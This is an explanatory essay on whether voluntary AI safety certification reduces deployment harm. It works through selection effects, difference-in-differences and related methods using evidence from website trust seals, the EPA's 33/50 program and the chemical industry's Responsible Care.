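# Does voluntary AI safety certification reduce harm? Separating its effect from the choice to join

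## How certified firms can have fewer harms without certification causing it

AI safety certification is a statement by an outside body that a firm, one of its AI products or its system for managing AI meets a stated standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and inspection, similarly defines it as "third-party attestation" and notes that this assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee. The certifier may be a commercial auditor or an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a state approves to check AI systems against safety standards. Much of this activity is voluntary. California passed a law for designating IVOs in September 2026, but the law does not require developers to hire one, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury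 and colleagues, 2026). Other early schemes include Connecticut's pilot of independent AI verification and ISO/IEC 42001 certification of companies that deploy AI.

Certification is meant to reduce deployment harm: injury, loss or rights violations that an AI system causes in use, rather than a poor test score. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists such harms in its definition of an AI incident: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these but has not is a "hazard". In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors of the largest developers to look also at deliberate misuse, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Kalkar and colleagues point out that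 the setting matters, since one model may both draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs outside verification.

If certified firms have fewer incidents than uncertified ones, certification may have made them safer, or the firms that applied may already have been safer.

### Splitting the gap in two

For a firm that joins a certification program, Y(1) is the number of incidents it has in the following year, and Y(0) is the number it would have had if it had stayed out. The treatment effect for that firm is Y(1) − Y(0), so a negative number means less harm. Nobody can observe both numbers, because a member's Y(0) is a counterfactual, which the economist Scott Cunningham, in *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, calls "an alternative history created only in our minds". At best, researchers can estimate the average effect for all the firms that joined. That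 average may not apply to the firms that stayed out, which may have had more to fix or been less willing to fix it.

A simple comparison sets members' Y(1) against non-members' Y(0). The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, in *The Experimental Ideal*, split that comparison into two parts by adding and subtracting the members' counterfactual:

observed gap = [members' average Y(1) − members' average Y(0)] + [members' average Y(0) − non-members' average Y(0)]

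The first bracket is the treatment effect on the firms that joined. The second is the selection effect, the part of the gap that would exist even if membership changed nothing. Data on which firms joined and which had incidents give only the sum of the two effects.

In a hypothetical industry of 100 firms, 40 are careful and have 2 incidents a year each, while 60 are careless and have 6 each. Certification has no effect on any of them, but it appeals more to careful firms, so 30 of them join, along with 10 careless ones.

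| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Total incidents | Incidents per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 30 | 10 | 120 | 3.00 |
| Non-members | 10 | 50 | 320 | 5.33 |

Members have 44% fewer incidents than non-members. The treatment effect is zero, and the selection effect accounts for the entire gap of 2.33 incidents per firm. If the program were abolished, the industry would still have 440 incidents a year, at the same firms.

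A researcher who knew which firms were careful could compare like with like and would find 2 against 2 and 6 against 6. Matching applies this idea by comparing each member with non-members that resemble it on recorded characteristics. However, datasets seldom record how careful a firm is, even when they include its size and sector. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* lists three reasons a profit-seeking firm might volunteer: to save money, to satisfy customers and investors, or to hold off regulation. Evaluators typically do not know which reason led a given firm to join, and either of the first two would have given it reason to improve even without the program.

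### When firms in trouble join

Selection can also make a useful program look useless. *The Experimental Ideal* illustrates this with a 2005 US survey in which people rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, compared with 2.07 for everyone else. The obvious explanation is that sick people go to hospitals, though hospitals may also do some damage.

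Careless firms may be more likely to join, just as sick people are more likely to seek treatment. Perhaps they want help, or a seal to show worried customers. Suppose that 10 careful and 30 careless firms in the invented industry join instead. If certification had no effect, members would average 5 incidents a year and non-members 4. If it cut every member's incidents by a fifth, both groups would average 4. An analyst who compared only those averages would wrongly conclude that certification did nothing, although it prevented 40 incidents a year.

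Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked about half a million popular websites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems registered for mailing lists and installed downloads to see which sites produced spam or spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Of the sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The rate was about 1% for BBBOnLine, a rival that vetted applicants more strictly, although that figure rests on only 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287.

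TRUSTe (2006) disputed the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both sides could be right, because if the sites that wanted a seal were bad enough to begin with, they could all have improved and still have been worse than the rest of the web. Shoppers can use Edelman's comparison to judge how reliable the seal was as a signal, but it doesn't show whether TRUSTe made its members better.

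Harrison recounts an old dispute over whether evaluations of voluntary energy conservation programs overstate or understate their benefits. One side argued that evaluations overstate them because the firms that volunteer have the lowest compliance costs. The other replied that volunteers may be the firms with the most to gain, which would have done less than non-participants without the program. Harrison concludes that understatement is more likely when a program pays a subsidy, because firms that have already made the investment cannot collect it. When the only reward is recognition, firms that have already paid for the investment are the most likely to join. By that reasoning, an AI safety certificate that offers only recognition should mostly attract firms already near the standard, while one that came with money or legal protection could attract firms further from it.

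Certified firms can also have fewer harms both because safer firms join and because certification reduces harm. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that requires certain processes and procedures but no particular injury rate. Certified US workplaces had fewer injuries than comparable ones before they joined, and their injuries fell further after certification. Attributing the whole gap to certification would therefore overstate how much it reduced injuries.

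### Four questions about a certificate

The question of whether certification reduces harm combines four questions that can have different answers: whether members improve, whether the label merely identifies firms that were safer anyway, whether buyers then move to those firms, and whether non-members also change.

A certificate can help buyers identify careful firms even if it doesn't change how any firm behaves. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a seal should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy firms are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In the first version of the invented industry, 75% of careful firms and 17% of careless firms hold the certificate, so it makes sense for a buyer to prefer certified firms even though certification has made no one safer.

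If certified firms are already safer and enough buyers choose them because of the certificate, harm falls without any firm changing its conduct. Suppose the 100 firms start with equal amounts of business, incidents rise in proportion to business, and a quarter of the non-members' business, equal to 15 firms' business, moves to members. Non-members' incidents drop from 320 to 240. At the members' rate, the business that moved produces 45 incidents, so members' incidents rise from 120 to 165. The industry total falls 8%, from 440 to 405. With a seal like TRUSTe's, the same movement of buyers would have increased harm.

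It is uncertain whether AI buyers would respond to certification. Edelman cites research by Michael Baye and John Morgan, which found that merchants with seals on comparison-shopping sites could charge more without losing customers. But current AI schemes give buyers little useful information, at least according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a paper that argues for a new certificate. It rated ten AI governance instruments and found only one, a Swiss consumer label, to be a strong signal to the market.

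Certification can change how non-members behave. They may copy members' practices, or take more care because customers ask why they aren't certified. They may also take less care. Drawing partly on studies of Responsible Care in the US chemical industry, Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that the costs of failed self-regulation often fall on a whole industry rather than on the firm at fault. This encourages free riding, because a non-member can benefit from the better reputation its competitors have paid for without spending anything itself.

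Comparing members with non-members can show only whether certification causes members to improve, and only under assumptions. It misses the reduction in harm from buyers who switch firms. It also uses non-members to estimate what would have happened without the program, which doesn't work if the program has changed them too.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Most of the better studies of voluntary programs start from difference-in-differences, which compares the change among members with the change among non-members over the same period. In the first version of the industry, members averaged 3 incidents and non-members 5.33 before anyone had a certificate. Over the next year, a better monitoring tool reaches every firm and prevents half an incident at each. This time certification also has a small effect, preventing another half an incident at each member.

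| Incidents per firm | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 3.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Non-members | 5.33 | 4.83 | −0.50 |
| Difference | −2.33 | −2.83 | −0.50 |

Comparing the two groups in the second year alone gives an effect of −2.83, nearly six times the true effect of −0.50. Following members from one year to the next gives −1.00, twice the true effect, because that change also includes the effect of the monitoring tool. Harrison warns that measuring this way, against a reference year instead of against business as usual, tends to overstate what a program achieved. Subtracting the non-members' change from the members' change gives the correct effect of −0.50.

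The effect on members equals the change they had minus the change they would have had without joining. Nobody can observe that second change, so the researcher uses the non-members' change instead. This is valid if the two groups would have changed equally without the program, an assumption called parallel trends. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) sets out this reasoning in algebra.

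*Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) stresses that parallel trends concerns changes, not levels. Members can be much safer than non-members from the start, as long as the selection effect is the same size in both years (−2.33 here) and so cancels out. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in the years before the program. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but it still concerns what would have happened to members without the program, which no one can observe.

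Certified firms can have fewer incidents for reasons other than certification. A firm might hire a new safety chief who applies for a certificate and also fixes the product, in which case incidents would have fallen without the certificate. Or a firm that averages four incidents a year might have eight one year by chance, join in alarm, and then return to four, with certification playing no part in the drop.

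The result also depends on the choice of scale, which *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* (2019) describes as a well-known limitation. Suppose certification does nothing and the monitoring tool prevents a quarter of all incidents instead of half an incident per firm. Members go from 3 incidents to 2.25, and non-members from 5.33 to 4. Comparing the absolute changes makes certification appear to have added 0.58 incidents per member. Comparing the percentage changes shows no effect, since both groups fell by 25%. When selection gives members a much lower starting level, the two scales can give opposite answers about whether a program helps or hurts.

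*A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) states two further assumptions that matter in practice. The first is that joining has no effect before it happens. TRUSTe's reply to Edelman shows how easily certification breaks this assumption. If every site must make changes before it gets the seal, a study that treats the award date as the start of membership counts those improvements in the "before" year and misses them. The second assumption is that one firm's joining does not affect another firm's outcome. Suppose there was no monitoring tool, and the non-members in the table improved by half an incident because they copied the members. The program would then have prevented 40 incidents among members and 30 among non-members, but difference-in-differences would estimate that it prevented 20.

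### What counts as a fall in harm

All these sums treat an incident count as if it measured harm, and it does so only once exposure and detection are under control.

Exposure is the amount of use over which harms are counted, such as miles driven or decisions made. A hiring tool that screens a million applicants will wrong more people than an equally good one that screens a thousand. Membership can itself change exposure. When a quarter of the non-members' business moved to members, incidents per firm rose from 3 to 4.13 among members and fell from 5.33 to 4 among non-members. Difference-in-differences on those counts would make certification look considerably harmful, even though total harm fell and no firm became less safe. Incidents per unit of business did not change in either group, so an analysis of rates would correctly show that members had not improved, but it would leave out the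 35 incidents that the switch prevented.

A detection effect is a change in recorded harm caused by a change in how thoroughly incidents are noticed and reported, rather than by a change in harm itself. Suppose a firm has 6 real incidents a year and records half of them. Certification then requires it to keep a proper log. Real incidents fall by a fifth, to 4.8, but the firm now records 80% of them, so its recorded incidents rise 28%, from 3 to 3.84. Certification can also make a firm look safer than it is, because a firm that could lose its certificate has a motive to record fewer incidents. Difference-in-differences does not correct either error, since the firm's record-keeping changes at the same time as it joins.

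Voluntary programs have a poor history of requiring monitoring and reporting. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 did not require monitoring at all. For AI, Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no standardized, mandatory channel for reporting failures, whereas aviation has one. The OECD built its incident monitor from public sources, so it misses harms that no public source reports, and public sources are more likely to report a famous company's mistakes than an obscure one's.

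The most reliable remedy is for an outside party to measure members and non-members in the same way. Edelman's study came close, because SiteAdvisor tested sites without regard to who held a seal. But TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, and a site with sign-up forms and downloads can fail more tests than a static page. When Edelman compared only sites with such features, TRUSTe's members still did worse than non-members, but by a smaller margin. BBBOnLine's apparent advantage became a disadvantage, though neither was statistically significant.

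## The EPA's 33/50 program for toxic releases

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, chloroform, lead and mercury. The program was named 33/50 after its goals of reducing national releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, both measured from 1988. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, note that companies faced no penalty for refusing to join or for dropping out, and did not have to set themselves a numerical target. The EPA gave those that joined a Certificate of Appreciation for their pledge, but did not certify anything about their pollution. Research on 33/50 therefore estimates the effect of a public pledge without an outside check.

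Economists often study the program because the pollution of both members and non-members is on record. Any firm with ten or more employees that produces any of about 320 listed pollutants must report its releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, count 10,167 invited firms, of which 1,294 accepted. Between 1990 and 1996, members' releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 59.3% and non-members' by 42.9%. The EPA reported that the program had reached its 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

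### Cuts the program could not have caused

The program measured reductions from 1988, so it was credited with three years of reductions that came before it. According to EPA figures in Bi and Khanna (2008), *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, releases fell 55% between 1988 and 1995, and 72% of that fall came after 1991. If releases in 1988 were 100, they were about 85 in 1991 and 45 in 1995, so they fell 47% during the program. A company that had cut its releases from 100 tons to 67 by 1990 had met the 1992 goal before it was invited, so it could join, make no further cuts and still count as a success.

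Bi and Khanna suggest that bad publicity from the first inventory figures prompted some of these early cuts. In Innes and Sam's sample, members had cut releases by 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, and non-members by 35.5%. This counts against critics' suspicion that firms joined because they had already made most of their cuts. The early baseline clearly inflated the program's total, but it did not necessarily make members look better than non-members.

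The law required some of the later cuts. Two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, damage the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, was phasing them out by 1996. They made up about 14% of releases in 1988. Bi and Khanna report that releases of these two fell by 86% during the program, while releases of the other 15 fell by 40%. If the two chemicals' share was still about 14% when the program began, they accounted for about a quarter of the total reduction.

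A researcher can remove this contribution by dropping the two chemicals from every firm's total. This matters most if members used more of them or gave them up faster than non-members. Other legal influences remain, because the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act classed the 33/50 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants, with control standards expected from 2000. Some firms probably began reducing their releases before then. Dropping all the chemicals facing regulation would leave nothing to study, so researchers instead control for the share of a plant's pollution made up of hazardous air pollutants.

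### Modelling who joins, then adjusting the outcome

The first of the main evaluations, Khanna and Damon's *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), found that the program led to a statistically significant decline in the US chemical industry's releases over 1991–93, after correcting for selection. Innes and Sam report that the estimated decline was less than 19%. Khanna and Damon also found that joining lowered firms' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability.

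Most research on 33/50 corrects for selection in two stages, an approach that goes back to the economist James Heckman's work in the 1970s. Unlike matching, this method tries to account for firms' unrecorded traits, using each firm's decision to join as a clue to them.

In the first stage, the researcher models each firm's choice to join by giving it a score, γw, where w stands for recorded traits such as size, industry and past inspections, and γ for the weights that best predict who joined. The firm joins if its score plus an unrecorded factor, u, is above zero. The researcher assumes that u follows a standard bell curve, so a firm's chance of joining is Φ(γw), the area under that curve to the left of its score.

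The second stage explains releases:

releases = effects of recorded traits + δ × membership + e

Here δ is the effect of joining, and e is all the unrecorded factors that affect releases. If conscientious managers are both more likely to join and quicker to cut pollution, u and e are correlated, and an ordinary regression wrongly counts the selection effect as part of δ.

To prevent this, the researcher works out how large u must have been, on average, for a firm with that score to choose as it did:

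- for a member, φ(γw) / Φ(γw)
- for a non-member, −φ(γw) / [1 − Φ(γw)]

where φ is the height of the bell curve. A member that had a 90% chance of joining gets a value of only 0.19, since its decision needs little explaining. A member that had a 10% chance gets 1.75, because something unrecorded must have pushed it in. A non-member that had a 90% chance gets −1.75. These values, built from what statisticians call the inverse Mills ratio, go into the outcome equation as one more variable. Its coefficient captures the link between u and e, which leaves δ to measure membership. The researcher must also adjust the standard errors, because the added variable is itself an estimate.

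The correction requires at least one recorded variable that affects releases only through its influence on joining (an instrumental variable, which the next section explains). Without an instrumental variable, the variable that the correction adds is a curved function of traits already in the outcome equation, and the result depends on u following exactly the assumed bell curve.

Few variables in the 33/50 data are likely to have affected whether a firm joined without also affecting its releases in other ways. The EPA invited the largest emitters first, and several studies use that early invitation to predict joining. But the agency chose those firms because of how much they polluted, which could also affect how fast they cut releases. In their plant-level study, Vidovic and Khanna leave a plant's 1988–90 change in releases out of the outcome equation, assuming that it affects later releases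 only through joining and the other variables in the model. This is a strong assumption to make about a plant's most recent cuts. Innes and Sam use past inspections and enforcement actions to predict joining, but a firm that wanted to avoid more inspections might have cut its releases without the program. They partly address this by controlling for the previous year's inspections.

### From success to no effect, and back

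Gamper-Rabindran (2006) excluded the two ozone-depleting chemicals and weighted the rest by toxicity. Weighting matters because a plant that switches to a more toxic chemical can release fewer pounds and do more harm. According to Bi and Khanna, the study found that the program's effect varied by industry and by whether the releases went to air, water or land, with reductions in some cases and none in others. Vidovic and Khanna count the study among those that found the program ineffective. The magazine Resources, probably referring to the same work, reported that participation led to higher emissions once the two chemicals were excluded.

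In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises*, Vidovic and Khanna (2007) studied manufacturing firms in 19 industry groups and concluded that the decline in releases between 1991 and 1995 came from a trend independent of the program. According to Bi and Khanna, the effect that Khanna and Damon had found disappeared once the model accounted for firms' earlier cuts and for changes common to all firms in a given year.

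Innes and Sam also allowed for common yearly changes and found a much larger effect than Khanna and Damon. They followed 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995 and estimated that the program cut members' releases by over 45% of their 1990 average, with 70–85% of the cut in the first year. Common yearly changes alone therefore can't explain why the studies disagree. Firms that joined with cuts already under way would also show an effect concentrated in the first year.

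The 45% estimate is also somewhat doubtful because it is much larger than the simple difference between members and non-members in the same sample. Members' releases fell by an average of 50.4% between 1991 and 1995 and non-members' by 33.9%, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. One reason for the larger estimate is that the correction for selection had a positive sign. Unrecorded traits that made firms more likely to join were associated with higher releases, so the model predicts that, without the program, members would have polluted more than their recorded traits suggest.

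A second reason may be that Innes and Sam's model measures releases in toxicity-weighted pounds and assumes the same yearly change in pounds for every firm, although members averaged 0.90 million in 1990 and non-members 0.12 million. If every firm had cut its releases by a third and the program had done nothing, average releases would have fallen by 0.30 million pounds among members and 0.04 million among non-members. The program effect estimated with such a model would tend to include the difference of 0.26 million pounds, about 29% of members' releases.

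Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, measured membership by plant rather than by firm. Earlier studies had counted a whole firm as a member even if only one of its plants took part. In the 2008 draft, member firms owned 5,832 plants, of which only 1,033 had joined. Counting the other 4,799 as members dilutes any effect. With plant-level membership, the published study found that members' releases fell significantly faster than non-members' over 1988–95. The result was weaker with firm-level membership data. The estimated difference in annual rates of reduction changed between versions, from 35% higher for members in the draft to 14.8% to 23.7% higher in Bi (2011), *The effectiveness of the voluntary 33/50 program*.

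Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 study also used plant-level data and mostly found no significant effect. Its main sample was 2,034 plants whose parent firms had all joined the program, and it compared the 126 plants that had made their own commitment with the 1,908 that had not. This comparison excludes the effect of the publicity a firm gets from joining, as the researchers intended. But the comparison plants also belonged to firms that had promised cuts, so the study could miss a real effect of the firm's pledge.

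The program may have reduced releases even where the study found no significant effect. In the first of the study's three main models, the estimate corresponds to a 43% cut in a plant's releases, with a 95% range from a 75% cut to a 29% rise. In the third model, the cut was statistically significant.

| Study | Sample | Distinctive choice | Estimated effect on releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | US chemical firms, 1991–93 | No allowance for common yearly changes | Cut of less than 19% |
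| Gamper-Rabindran | Plants, with all those of member firms counted as members | Dropped two chemicals being phased out | Varied by industry |
| Vidovic and Khanna, 2007 | Firms in 19 industry groups, 1991–95 | Allowed for earlier cuts and an existing trend | None |
| Innes and Sam | 319 manufacturing firms, 1989–95 | Modelled inspections and enforcement | Cut of over 45% |
| Vidovic and Khanna, 2011 | 2,034 plants of member firms, 1991–95 | Compared plants within member firms | Mostly not significant |
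| Bi and Khanna, 2012 | Plants, 1988–95 | Used each plant's own membership | Faster decline |

The program's apparent success first disappeared when researchers allowed for the trend, and it became a patchy effect when they dropped the two chemicals. Neither change settles whether the program worked. Innes and Sam still found a large cut after allowing for common yearly changes, and Bi and Khanna found in a draft that the effect extended to the other 15 chemicals.

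The choice of sample can remove the gap between members' and non-members' reductions before any modelling begins. Studies that use financial data are largely limited to publicly traded firms. Among the 368 such firms in Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 data, members cut releases by 42.4% between 1991 and 1995 and non-members by 43.6%. Among all the firms in the EPA's records, members cut releases by 41.8% and non-members by only 30.4%. Vidovic and Khanna also studied 8,583 plants, including those of private firms and non-members. The raw gap returned, with cuts of 50.9% for members and 38.6% for non-members, but they still found no significant effect of joining. When they followed the estimation method of a 2009 version of Bi and Khanna's paper, they got the opposite sign, with joining linked to higher releases at the 10% significance level.

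Across all firms in EPA records, members' releases fell 11 to 16 percentage points more than non-members', depending on the years. Estimates of how much of that gap the program caused depend on modelling choices that cannot be tested with the data, so 33/50 is weak evidence that a pledge alone reduces pollution.

### Inspections as a reason to join

Innes and Sam also asked what firms got in return for joining. The EPA described the program as "enforcement neutral", promising members no relief from inspections, though members had plenty to gain from such relief. In 1989–90 they averaged 13 Clean Air Act inspections, compared with fewer than 3 for non-members, and 42% had faced an enforcement action, compared with 10%. Much of this difference reflects size, since members had about seven times as many employees. But after controlling for size and other traits, a past enforcement action still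 raised the chance of joining by about 12 percentage points.

Members then seem to have received the relief. By 1995, joining had reduced inspections per plant by an estimated 37% in one model and the chance of an inspection by 26% in another. The chance of an enforcement action was 44% lower. Innes and Sam interpret this as an implicit bargain in which regulators scrutinize firms less if they volunteer, and they recommend such rewards to make voluntary programs work.

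The bargain complicates the evidence in two ways. First, firms in trouble with regulators had the strongest motive to join, and they may also have had the most pollution left to cut. Second, every firm had to report to the inventory, but firms supplied their own figures, and inspectors visited members less. If that made members' reports less accurate, part of the measured fall would be a detection effect.

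### Practices that lasted, and members that free-rode

Members changed how they handled waste, and some of the change outlasted the program. McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, followed about 12,000 plants from 1991 to 2013. They distinguished source reduction, which stops a plant from creating the pollutant, from recycling it, burning it for energy or treating it afterwards. Eaton Corporation, which joined in 1991, set out to reduce pollution at the source by replacing a chlorinated solvent it used to clean metal parts.

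| Effect of joining on the chance that a plant uses the practice for the 17 chemicals | 1991–95 | 1996–2004 | 2005–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source reduction | +9 points | −5 points | Not significant |
| Recycling | +13 points | +8 points | +20 points |
| Treatment | +35 points | +31 points | +24 points |

Members took up treatment more than any other practice, although the EPA ranked it lowest among these options. McGuire and colleagues think a program judged on outcomes alone may have led plants to pick the simplest and cheapest method. Member firms' plants also became more likely to recycle and treat chemicals that the program did not target.

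As McGuire and colleagues acknowledge, the EPA has no data on these practices from before the program, which seriously weakens the estimates. Member firms' plants may already have used treatment more than other plants in 1990, so a difference in 2010 could predate the program. The study uses the early invitation to correct for selection and controls for parent firms' 1990 emissions, but it can't compare how members' and non-members' practices changed from before the program.

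It is also unclear whether pollution itself stayed lower. According to Bi and Khanna's 2008 draft, a then-unpublished analysis by Sam and Innes found significantly lower releases among members during the program and in 1996–98. But McGuire and colleagues report that Bi and Khanna's 2012 study found no effect on emissions in the two years after the program ended.

Some members may have used the program as cover for polluting more. Zhang and Khanna (2020), in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement*, start from the premise that joining affects a plant in two opposite ways. It earns the plant goodwill and lighter regulation, which reduce the consequences of polluting, but it also invites scrutiny, and the more the plant emits, the more it risks being called a hypocrite. On this premise, below some level of emissions the goodwill outweighs the scrutiny,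 and a plant that joins pollutes more than it would have outside the program.

Zhang and Khanna tested this on plants that joined in 1991 and plants that never joined. Members above the threshold emitted 55.3% less than they would have as non-members. Members below it, whom Zhang and Khanna call free-riders, emitted 113.4% more. Ignoring the threshold gives an average cut of 24.9%. If that average were a simple mix of the two groups, between a fifth and a third of members would have been free-riders, depending on whether one averages percentages or logarithms. This is a rough calculation, because regression estimates need not combine that way. When Zhang and Khanna added plants that joined later, they no longer detected an increase below the threshold, only a smaller cut than above it.

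In their model, the program also puts more pressure on plants that stay out, which lowers those plants' emissions. Comparing members with non-members would then understate the program's effect and overstate the free-riders' increase in emissions. Only the least polluting free-riders in the model emit more than they did before the program.

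## Responsible Care in the US chemical industry

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US chemical trade association, launched a safety and environmental program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The program had detailed codes of conduct, which 33/50 lacked, and from 2005 it required certification by outside auditors. Researchers have therefore studied both the effect of membership and the added effect of certification, often using the same public inventory of toxic releases as the studies of 33/50.

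The industry wanted to repair its reputation after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favorable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one company from another. One firm's accident could therefore hurt all the others. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that this spillover harm increased after a major industry crisis and decreased once Responsible Care existed. Firms could benefit from that protection whether or not they polluted less.

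Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes specified practices but not the results firms had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox note that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

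Outsiders had trouble finding out whether members complied. In 1992, the Public Interest Research Group called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Only about 19 answered all nine (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

### Fixed effects and the few firms that switched

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the emissions expected from a plant of its size and line of business in that year. Members were larger and better known than non-members, and also polluted more than their size and industry would predict. Simply comparing members' emissions with non-members' would therefore make the program look harmful even if it had no effect.

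King and Lenox therefore studied how fast firms improved. After controlling for each firm's emissions, size, visibility and focus on chemicals, they found that members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 a year, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.40 in firms' yearly changes. They found no significant difference in a second model that used fixed effects.

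A fixed-effects model gives every firm its own constant:

improvement = the firm's constant + effects of traits that change + δ × membership + error

The constant absorbs everything about the firm that stays the same, recorded or not, such as its culture or the age of its plants. The estimate of δ, the effect of membership, then comes from comparing each firm's years in the program with its own years outside it. Fixed effects don't control for changes that happen when a firm joins, such as the arrival of a new safety chief.

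The method estimates the effect of membership only from firms whose membership status changed. If a firm was a member throughout and cut its emissions by 8% every year, the model cannot separate the program's effect from the firm's own constant. A firm that cut emissions by 5% a year until it joined in 1993, and by 7% a year afterwards, does provide evidence, once the researcher accounts for changes at other firms. Responsible Care had few such firms, since membership grew only from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Late joiners may also have responded differently from the founding members.

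The estimate was imprecise because there were so few switchers. At firm level it was worse for the program than in the first model (−0.070 instead of −0.045), but its standard error was almost three times as large. The 95% range runs from −0.148 to +0.008, so the data are consistent with anything from a marked slowdown to a very slight improvement.

King and Lenox also compared the same members before and after 1990, which was possible without relying on switchers because the association had introduced the program for all its members at once. Non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 or 12 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by 1 or 2. The gap remained significant with fixed effects. However, the data cover at most three annual changes before the program, which is a short record for judging whether the two groups had been on parallel trends.

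King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to the firms that stayed out and pushed them to improve, in which case this comparison would hide a benefit. Members may also have reported their 1990 emissions more fully than other firms, or the remaining cuts may have been harder for them to make.

### Using pressure on a firm's other plants

An instrumental variable changes the chance of joining but affects harm only through joining. Suppose there are 200 similar chemical plants. The owners of 100 plants face strict local rules at their *other* plants, which makes joining Responsible Care more attractive, and 60 of these plants are in the program. The owners of the remaining 100 face no such pressure, and 40 of those plants are in the program. Pollution averages 98 units per plant in the first group and 100 in the second.

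If pressure elsewhere affects these plants only through membership, the 2-unit gap must come from the extra memberships. There are 20 more members per 100 plants, so each membership cuts pollution by 2 ÷ 0.20 = 10 units. The calculation doesn't compare members with non-members, so it avoids the selection effect. The result applies to plants whose membership depended on the pressure and may not hold for those that would have joined anyway.

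Dividing by a small number also magnifies mistakes. If the pressure had directly cut pollution by 1 unit at these plants, the true effect of membership would be 5 units, half the estimate.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, applied this method to Responsible Care. A firm joins as a whole, but pollution happens at individual plants. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If political pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the company, and if Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. But the pressure in New Jersey should not directly change pollution in Louisiana. Their measures of pressure included the share of pollution at the firm's other plants that was subject to strict federal standards, and characteristics of the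 neighborhoods around those plants.

This method cannot work for firms with a single plant. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used two instruments: whether the firm belonged to the association before the program existed, and how common membership was in the plant's branch of the industry. Firms that belonged before 1989 had joined for lobbying and other services, and the program was later added to their membership. These instruments require a different assumption, that long-standing members would have polluted as much as comparable firms if the association had never created the program.

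The published study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, compared with an average fall of 4% a year across all plants. The earlier draft had a smaller sample, and its main estimate was a rise of about 5%, with a 95% range from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. It found a rise of 7–9%, significant at the 10% level, only in some specifications. The size of the increase is uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

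In the draft, cleaner plants were the most likely to pollute more as members. Membership significantly raised estimated pollution per employee in about 35% of the yearly observations of member plants and significantly lowered it in about 1%. Zhang and Khanna similarly found that the free-riders in the 33/50 program were the plants with lower emissions.

### Why the raw trends favor the program

According to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft, members' average toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, while non-members' fell by 2.6%. Those rates compound to falls of about 71% and 23% over ten years. These trends alone would make the program look very effective.

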